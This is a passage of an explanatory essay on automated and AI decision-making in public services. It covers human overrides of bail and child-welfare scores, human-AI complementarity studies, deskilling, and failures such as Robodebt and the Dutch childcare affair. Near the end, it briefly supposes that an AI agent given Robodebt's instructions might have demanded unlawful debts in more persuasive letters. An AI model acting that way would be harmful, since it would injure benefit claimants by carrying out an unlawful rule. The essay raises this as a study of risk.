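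Using another company's model for the appeal would be of limited help. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, perhaps because developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. But models do differ on some legal questions. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes choosing a model as choosing among competing philosophies of contract. He recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice with several systems. The safest second opinion probably comes from a reviewer, human or machine, whose errors have differed from the first model's, which an office can check by comparing their past decisions.

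### When values change

A system's consistency can also become a problem over time. Models learn from old text, including rulings that reflect what earlier judges thought was fair, while precedent keeps changing as new rulings come in, as Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT* notes. If courts and offices relied on these models, the values in the training data could last longer than they otherwise would.

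*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way this could reinforce itself. Models learn people's beliefs and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. Developers then train new models on what those users write. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person has their own evidence and also listens to the AI, which has only what people tell it. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. In the next round, the AI learns from their inflated confidence.

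Whether this matters depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving another's stated evidence full weight, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth. The group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and otherwise finds the truth. With 100 caseworkers and trust of 0.2 on both sides, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so they lock in an error. With trust of 0.05 it is 0.25, and they don't.

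The calculation behind this low threshold assumes that the caseworkers never talk to each other and never discount the AI for repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions. The calculation concerns a fixed fact, whereas a society's view of what is fair can change even if the old view wasn't a factual error. For the calculation to apply to values, the loop would also have to make people so confident in the old view that new experiences and arguments hardly moved them.

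The researchers also simulated the process with 100 artificial people, who consulted a central AI about controversial opinions from an online forum. In one run, the simulated people began in two camps and ended up close together after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same small language model played all of them and the AI they consulted.

Real conversations provide better evidence. Qiu and colleagues analysed messages that people had sent to OpenAI's GPT models and found that the range of concepts dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower, but in some cases diversity increased over time. The drops fit the hypothesis, but they may also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or kinds of tasks. Nobody has measured whether courts or benefit offices that use AI are slower to change their values.

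Defenders of AI can reply that a model is easier to update than a profession. American federal judges serve for life, and the judges in the car-accident experiment tended to follow a rule that had stopped being dominant half a century earlier. A developer can retrain a model in months, and an office can change the model's instructions in an afternoon. Katz and Zamir's models switched from deciding by law to deciding by justice as soon as the researchers told them to. This reply is strong when a legislature or court has already announced the new value and someone only has to pass it on to the model.

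The argument that AI systems can be updated quickly is less convincing when nobody has announced a change yet. The law often changes because one judge departs from a rule and gives reasons, and other judges then follow or reject the departure. If a formalist system decided every case, the first departure might never happen. Fast updates also give a lot of power to whoever writes the instructions, because one sentence would be enough to make a change that once required persuading hundreds of judges.

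Because the models tend to follow either law or justice, an office could run each file twice, once telling the model to apply the rule and once telling it to do what is fair, and send a person the cases where the answers differ. If the same kind of case kept appearing, such as claimants who missed the deadline because of a stroke, the office could ask the legislature to change the rule. This method would only be as good as the model's standard of fairness, which might also be out of date.

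## Whether a person in the loop improves decisions

Sending difficult cases to a person helps only if the person decides them better than the system would have. How often that happens depends partly on how often the system is wrong.

### How accurate an override has to be

When a person overrides an AI system's yes-or-no decision, the override corrects an error if the system was wrong and creates one if it was right. Overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if the system was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

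This standard is hard to meet when the system is good. If the system errs in 10% of cases, random overrides would fall on errors one time in ten, so a caseworker's overrides must fall on errors at five times that rate to break even. If conditions change and the system errs in 30% of cases, about 1.7 times the random rate is enough (50 ÷ 30).

Suppose the caseworker reviews 1,000 decisions and overrides 30% of the system's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones:

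| | System errs in 10% of cases | System errs in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without her | 100 | 300 |
| Errors she corrects | 30 | 90 |
| Right answers she spoils | 45 | 35 |
| Errors with her | 115 | 245 |

Her skill is the same in both columns. While the system works well, she makes the results slightly worse, because there are nine right answers she could spoil for each wrong one she could correct. After the change, she prevents 55 errors. An office that tested her in a stable year might therefore remove her shortly before a change that made her useful.

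The example assumes that she spots the new errors as easily as the old ones, but she may not if the change has also made her experience outdated. It also counts all errors equally. If wrongly refusing a sick claimant is five times as bad as accepting a bad excuse, she should override a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in six.

### Judges who overrule a bail score

Real overrides are hard to assess because the result of following the algorithm is sometimes unknown. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that defendant would have behaved on release. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) overcomes this problem for bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored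 each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

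M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or face a new arrest. A positive result means that the judge's discretion did harm. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks them in the same order, gets a result of zero.

To estimate the algorithm's figure, the researchers needed to know how all low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released, including those a judge had kept in jail. They relied on the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random, so judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, a judge who releases 80% sees misconduct in 14% of those released, and a judge who releases 90% sees it in 16%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone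 gives 18%. The researchers made such estimates for many scores.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

These better judges were similar to the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts that the algorithm also had. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so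 something beyond those facts was helping them. The other judges did worse than the model predicted from those facts, so whatever else influenced their decisions mostly added noise.

In a survey, the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Unrelated events also swayed the worse judges more. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

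A court could not let the best 10% of judges override the algorithm and require the rest to follow it, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The judges also had little opportunity to show what a person can add. They usually decided from a written report, before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes. The report mentioned some things the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but much of the time the judges were rereading the same evidence the algorithm used, as the caseworker does when she accepts or rejects a recommendation in seconds.

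A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a more favourable picture of human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from bail hearings randomly assigned to show the judge a risk score's recommendation or withhold it. The judge went against the score in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but always following it would have made them less accurate, as would leaving them to a language model. Relying on the score alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

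Both results may be right. The Wisconsin score tended to be harsher than the judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues count unnecessary bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in leniency by fixing the release rate. A score can rank defendants well but recommend bail for too many of them, in which case a judge can improve on it just by being more lenient. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They find that judges often override the scores, but that there is little evidence on when overriding helps.

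### Staff who resisted a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally gave child-welfare staff false scores, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. The staff decide which hotline calls to investigate, and since August 2016 they have used a screening tool that scores families from 1 to 20. For a time, faulty database queries gave the tool zeros in place of some data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen.

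When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, but around 30% of the others. Their extra concern was usually justified, since after investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They still investigated 57% of the calls that were wrongly marked, compared with 66% of all marked calls. Below the highest scores, staff showed no clear sign of recognising overestimates.

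The hotline staff did better than most of the bail judges, and their circumstances may explain why. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that the staff had heard the call, could look up the correct records and had time to do so. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they don't know which mattered most.

The test was also easier in some ways. Most of the errors were small, and staff only had to respond to what they learned from the caller and the records, without needing to realise that the tool was broken. The fault changed the tool but not the families, so the staff's experience was just as relevant as before.

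### Scores that people hardly follow

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in university admissions that tested more directly whether a score sways experts. The researchers trained two models on slightly different records of past applicants to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officer saw the more favourable score, even when the two models disagreed widely.

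This is good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that the officers chose well, because admissions decisions have no correct answer to check against. Officers who disregard the arbitrary part of a score may disregard the useful part too. The university also presented the score as a rough guide, for example for deciding which files to read early, and attached no recommendation to it.

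A recommendation may have more influence than a bare score. Kentucky's judges already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk when a 2011 law recommended that they stop demanding money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the economist Alex Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. With the algorithm unchanged, lenient decisions rose by 50% just below the line and did not change just above it. Albright's explanation is that the legislature would now share the blame if a defendant the judges released committed a crime. The caseworker has similar protection from blame when she accepts a recommendation to refuse.

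Overrides can also change who bears the errors, for better or worse. Lee and colleagues cite research on the Allegheny hotline in which staff reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. They also cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

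### Whether two heads are better than one

Researchers use the terms complementarity and synergy for cases where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of results), with a small correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

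The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The new papers hardly overlap with the old ones, but the pattern is the same:

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
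| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than whichever of them is better at the task alone. When Csaszar and his colleagues combined the best investor's ranking of new ventures with the best model's, the combined ranking also did worse than the better of the two.

The average in the 2024 review hides a large difference that depends on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone where people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people in the same study identified birds, they were right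 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which scored 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer.

If the reviews are right, better AI makes a human check less useful in ordinary conditions. But an office does not always know whether the person or the AI performs better, and the answer can change when conditions do. The reviews measure average performance in conditions each experimenter chose, so they miss any value a person has as a safeguard when conditions change. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone also slightly favours the one working alone, because the higher score is more likely to have been lucky.

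The evidence on generative AI is limited despite the number of papers. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and when the researchers left out the eight most unusual, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The agents that read the papers could also have made mistakes. A second AI system found no wrong figures in the entries for 30 papers, but the researchers consider their checks too small to establish reliability.

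Both reviews provide some evidence for dividing a task between people and AI. In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and machines in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 review, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better, but this analysis was exploratory and the studies differed in other ways.

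In medicine, combining doctors with AI has both succeeded and failed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women, in which doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, however, doctors made almost no use of GPT-4's good advice. Those with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

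Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show mathematically why even a perfectly rational person may struggle to benefit from an AI system. They consider someone who knows how good her own judgement is but is unsure how good the system is. She can find a way of using its predictions that is sure to improve hers only if

γ < δ × s

Here δ is the weakest link she thinks possible between the system's predictions and the truth, and γ is the largest overlap she thinks possible between the system's errors and her own, both measured as covariances. The term s is the share of the variation in her judgements that is due to error. If δ is 0.5, the overlap must be below 0.1 when s is 0.2 and below 0.3 when s is 0.6. So when she and the system tend to make the same mistakes, she can count on a benefit only if the system is good or she is bad at the task. If their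 errors are unrelated or tend to cancel out, any dependable link between the system's predictions and the truth is enough.

In the forecasting and social-science data examined, people's and language models' errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but didn't consistently remove it. This result concerns guarantees, so someone who has a good record of the system's past accuracy could still benefit despite shared errors, although that record is least useful just after conditions change.

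### What happens to the person over time

Most of these experiments are short, while officials may work with the same system for years. Automation bias can lead them to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on such systems, while having to account for their decisions made them rely less. Sánchez reports that doctors with training in how AI works still followed its bad advice. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues mention, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is worse than intervening at random.

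The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest, including the hardest ones, and to take over when the machine fails. But people lose skills they seldom use, so the operator will be out of practice when the work is most difficult. If an AI agent handled routine appeals in a benefit office, the caseworker might see only the unusual ones, after years without deciding an ordinary one. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial control, and she argued that skills fade without measuring how quickly.

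Researchers have since tried to measure this loss in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas and other growths that could turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports that in a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists, the share of examinations without AI that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors had begun using AI routinely. But the study only compared two periods, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

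A Norwegian trial has now followed doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recorded 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. They counted how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
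| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This weakens the case for rapid deskilling but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Most doctors did only about 100 to 300 examinations with the software, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer after they stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues also left out growths smaller than 5 mm, which are easy to miss. Learning with AI might even build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had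 used AI performed better later, but it covered only six endoscopists.

People may also keep their skill but lose the habit of checking. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think a question through, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article doesn't say how large the effect was, and an experiment may not reproduce the habits of an official with years of training.

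The form of the advice may explain why the results for the hotline and the admissions office differ from Spatola's. In both places staff saw a number and had to form their own view from other material, whereas the caseworker sees an answer and can accept it without forming a view. This explanation also fits the Kentucky evidence, but nobody has tested it by giving the same officials the same system in both forms for several years.

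### When a human check adds value

To improve on a system's decisions, a reviewer needs relevant information that the system lacks or ignores, such as a broken leg, a caller's tone of voice or a hospital letter that nobody scanned. The better bail judges appear to have used such information well, but most of their colleagues had access to the same reports and made their decisions worse. Information helps only if the reviewer can tell what matters. An agent that reads the whole file also leaves fewer facts for the reviewer to add.

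The reviewer's errors also need to differ from the system's. If an AI summary omits the hospital stay and the caseworker reads only the summary, her approval adds almost nothing, however careful she is. She is more likely to notice the omission if she looks at the original file and forms a view before seeing the recommendation. Five-minute rulings like those planned in Nevada would leave little time for that.

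Finally, reviewers need feedback to learn which of their overrides were right, but many public services provide it for only one kind of mistake. McKay points out that judges may hear about people they wrongly released but never about people they wrongly detained. Judges can learn to be harsh as a result, whether or not they have an algorithm. The caseworker has a similar problem with claimants she wrongly refuses.

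An office can create the missing feedback by fully investigating a random sample of cases, including some where the caseworker overrode the system and some where she agreed with it. The office would then learn whether the system had been wrong in more than half of the cases she overrode, and how many errors she had let through when she agreed. A sudden rise in the errors she let through could be the first sign that conditions had changed.

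## What is gained and lost in services that society depends on

Investigating a sample of cases in full takes staff time, which governments often automate to save. According to the Australian Senate report *Automated decision-making*, automation could also make decisions more accurate and consistent. A computer can serve people at night and on weekends. We have to weigh these gains against what happens to people whose cases the system decides wrongly, and whether an office can recover when the system fails.

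### The harm of waiting

In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) describes long waits as one of the faults that too often speed up older people's decline. Slow decisions can therefore harm people, just as wrong refusals can.

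A made-up example shows how much delay can matter. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and putting right a wrong refusal takes 200 days:

| | Caseworkers | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first decision | 60 days | 1 day |
| People wrongly refused | 60 | 80 |
| Days without the benefit before a decision | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| Days without it after a wrong refusal | 12,000 | 16,000 |
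| Total days without it | 72,000 | 17,000 |

The agent makes more mistakes than the caseworkers, but people spend far less time without money in total. The caseworkers would do better only if a wrong refusal took more than 2,950 days, or about eight years, to correct, which could happen because some people never appeal. The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. With the agent, 80 people go without the benefit for more than six months, while everyone else hardly waits.

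Faster decisions help only when people are waiting for a decision. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 older Australians were waiting for home care at a level the government had already approved, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The minister blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers, which an assessment algorithm would not fix. More than 6,400 people had died while waiting. Many were probably so frail that they would have died anyway, but they died without the help they were waiting for.

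Inconsistent decisions also do harm, but the harm is harder to see because a claimant rarely learns what another official would have decided. If a benefit office is as inconsistent as the Harris County magistrates were, an accurate system that treats like cases alike would help many people who now lose because of which official decides their claim.

Good measurements of these gains are scarce. One comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, which cut workload by 44%. That would save 88,000 readings in a programme that needs 200,000. The trial had a comparison group, which government figures usually lack. For example, the UAE government reported 308 million digital transactions in a year and 92% customer satisfaction with priority services, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Those figures measure use and satisfaction,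 but not how much AI contributed or how many decisions were wrong.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated it for ten months. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The scheme compared the income people had declared to the benefits department with the figure their employers had given the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often a whole year. But Australian law bases benefits on what someone actually earned in each fortnight.

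Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job and earns nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. In the 13 fortnights without work, this person is entitled to the full A$600. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so the system assumes an income of A$1,000 in each of them:

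- assumed entitlement: 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200 a fortnight
- assumed overpayment: (600 − 200) × 13 = A$5,200

With the scheme's 10% penalty, the person would owe A$5,720 for benefits they had received lawfully. According to Austaxpolicy, students were especially likely to be affected by this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked employers for details. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and expected people to disprove the debts themselves. Some debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Some letters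 went to old addresses, and many people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online process had debts based on averaging.

Many people noticed the fault. In-house lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In December 2016 the main body for welfare charities explained the errors to the minister. Members of the appeals tribunal set debts aside because an average could not prove what a person had earned, but the department corrected only those cases and kept averaging. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after two people took their cases to the Federal Court.

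The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had been dishonest to hide that it had no legal basis.

Robodebt is often cited as a case of machines replacing human judgement, and they did replace it in individual files. Lawyers and tribunal members still exercised judgement, but for years it made no difference to the scheme. Noticing that a rule doesn't fit helps only if someone who can change the rule is willing to listen. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended giving frontline staff better ways to provide feedback and requiring managers to review it and respond.

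### A risk score, a harsh law and a sudden cut

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a model to score applications by risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The model used nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. In an April 2026 opinion article, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, write that the system led to false fraud accusations against about 35,000 families. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros they did not owe, and some families lost their homes.

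The model influenced whom officials examined but did not set the penalty. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a family that couldn't prove it had paid a small part of the childcare costs itself might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. A milder law would have made even a biased score much less harmful, because the penalty would still have been ruinous under a fairer model, though spread more evenly.

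Arkansas used an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how much home care disabled people should get. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that in Arkansas and Idaho, people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost 20 to 50% of their care overnight. Courts eventually stopped the systems, but by then some patients had suffered avoidable medical complications.

These figures don't show whether the nurses had always allotted the right number of hours. Even if they had sometimes allotted too many, a nurse who visits can see that a patient cannot get out of bed alone, and can cut that patient's hours gradually or not at all. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, even the creators of the Arkansas system could not fully explain how it worked. A patient who wanted to appeal therefore had little to argue against.

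### When the law changes and the software does not

A later Australian failure is a simpler example of a change in conditions. In April 2022, a new law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel job seekers' payments for failing to meet their obligations. Nobody added this step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports, and officials didn't consider each case themselves. The department found out only in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising on another matter raised the problem, and then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

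The software did what its developers had built it to do, so it produced no error messages. But the aim had changed, and the people who drafted the new law did not know how the system worked. A caseworker who had read about the law might have asked why nobody was applying it, but the officials in this case had got used to the automatic result.

Australia now has a similar dispute about aged care. Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much funding older people get for care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, but cannot change the result. The government wanted consistent decisions, so it removed the power to override the algorithm, against expert advice, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a mistake of one level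 can cost someone A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

The assessment combines 11 tests. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57% of assessments (0.95¹¹). Most single errors might not change the funding level, but nobody has published evidence of how well the levels match people's needs. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026.

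In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, called the department's handling of the system unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he recommended changing the law so assessors can override the algorithm. One family had complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out that the investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy. We therefore don't know how often it is wrong. The government expects an independent review in the first half of 2027.

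Overrides might make the decisions worse, as they did for most of the bail judges. But the assessors are better placed than those judges because they have interviewed the person at length. The department also lost information when it barred overrides. If assessors could record disagreements, a sudden rise in them for one illness would show where to look for a fault.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents

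None of these systems was a language-model agent. Robodebt applied a simple rule, and the royal commission described its automation as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring model. The Arkansas and aged-care algorithms calculate an amount of care from the answers to an assessment.

Bhardwaj, in *The limits of AI*, distinguishes "reliable" AI, tested in well-understood conditions, from "frontier" AI such as new language models, whose behaviour is less predictable. He would allow untested or opaque AI in critical public services only with strict human oversight. That is sensible advice, but simple systems can also cause harm, as Robodebt did using basic arithmetic.

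An agent could avoid some of these errors. It could see from a payslip that someone had stopped work in December, or ask the employer for the missing dates. It could read the 2022 law and point out that the cancellation procedure was out of date. But officials designed Robodebt to treat averages as proof of income, and the models that Katz and Zamir tested mostly followed the rule they were given. So an agent with Robodebt's instructions might have demanded the same money, and its letters might have been clearer and more persuasive.

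Other causes of harm in these cases had little to do with the type of technology. People had to disprove claims about themselves without the records they needed. The department could send demands much faster than anyone could check them, and the officials who could have stopped the scheme had promised savings. An office that replaces its old software with an AI agent could still have all of these problems.

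### One mistake, many people

A shared system can turn scattered mistakes into one large failure. Suppose 100 benefit offices each serve 1,000 claimants, and each office has a 1% chance per year of adopting a rule that harms all its claimants. If the offices make their mistakes independently, about one office a year will harm its 1,000 claimants. If they all use the same model, and it has the same 1% chance of adopting such a rule, most years will pass without harm, but about once a century the model will harm all 100,000 claimants at once.

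The average harm is the same in both cases, but charities and tribunals that could help 1,000 people in a year could not help 100,000. Help can also be harder to get when several services share a model. A family that wrongly loses its housing support may need emergency help from another agency, but that agency is less likely to give it if its system misreads the same document in the same way.

One advantage of large failures is that people notice them. Robodebt's errors were widely reported about three months after its full launch. By contrast, Australia's benefits agencies had been apportioning income unlawfully since 2003 and only became aware of this in October 2020, according to The Mandarin's *Services Australia in ombud hotseat over unlawful income apportionment*. That mistake affected about 100,000 actual and potential debts. Officials who follow the same instructions can therefore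 also share an error for many years. A shared model is also easier to correct than the habits of thousands of people, if its owners want to correct it.

Automation can also produce disputes faster than staff can resolve them. If one in ten people had contested Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, and each dispute had taken three hours, as Nevada's unemployment appeals do, the department would have needed 150 people working 40 hours a week to keep up. An office that automates its decisions without enlarging its appeals staff may shorten the wait for a first decision but leave people who got a wrong one waiting for a correction. It could reduce this harm by paying approved claims at once but giving people time to respond before it stops a payment or collects a debt.

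### Suppliers and the way back

A service that depends on a supplier can be left without support. Schmitz and Bryson point out that a government may value a system far more than its supplier does, so the supplier may neglect its maintenance or security. The supplier could also go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, and a government that cannot do without a system could be blackmailed with it. Having several suppliers helps only if the office can switch between them, and for that it needs its own copies of the instructions, test cases and records.

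Going back to human decisions may be even harder. Checking a single week of Robodebt's notices by hand at the old rate would have taken the officers a year. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. An office that has cut its staff, and whose remaining staff are out of practice, would find the switch difficult in an emergency.

Schmitz and Bryson say a public service needs enough employees to handle crises and staff turnover without losing its institutional knowledge. Part of the money saved by automation should therefore pay for people who are not strictly necessary in a normal week. These spare staff are easy to cut when budgets are tight, because nobody notices their absence until the system fails.

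The office also needs to know what the system decided and why. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts, and many people no longer had the payslips they needed to correct the amounts. AI could improve on this. Schmitz and Bryson argue that well-designed systems can make an organisation more transparent, for example by keeping complete and searchable records of decisions. They also warn that digital systems do not guarantee this, so a government has to demand such records when it buys a system.

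### Half a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for agents in public services. On 23 April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would use AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to the state news agency WAM's report *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). The government expects faster services, higher productivity and lower costs. It will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they make the change.

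Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent's mistake could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed, and that a long chain of automated steps could hide where the mistake had started. They also object to assessing officials by speed of adoption, which they call "a vendor's metric". Their examples all come from older systems and so don't show how often agents would fail. But their objection about incentives is strong whatever the technology. Officials pressed on with Robodebt because they wanted to deliver what ministers had asked for, and a minister assessed on speed has a reason to ignore the first complaints.

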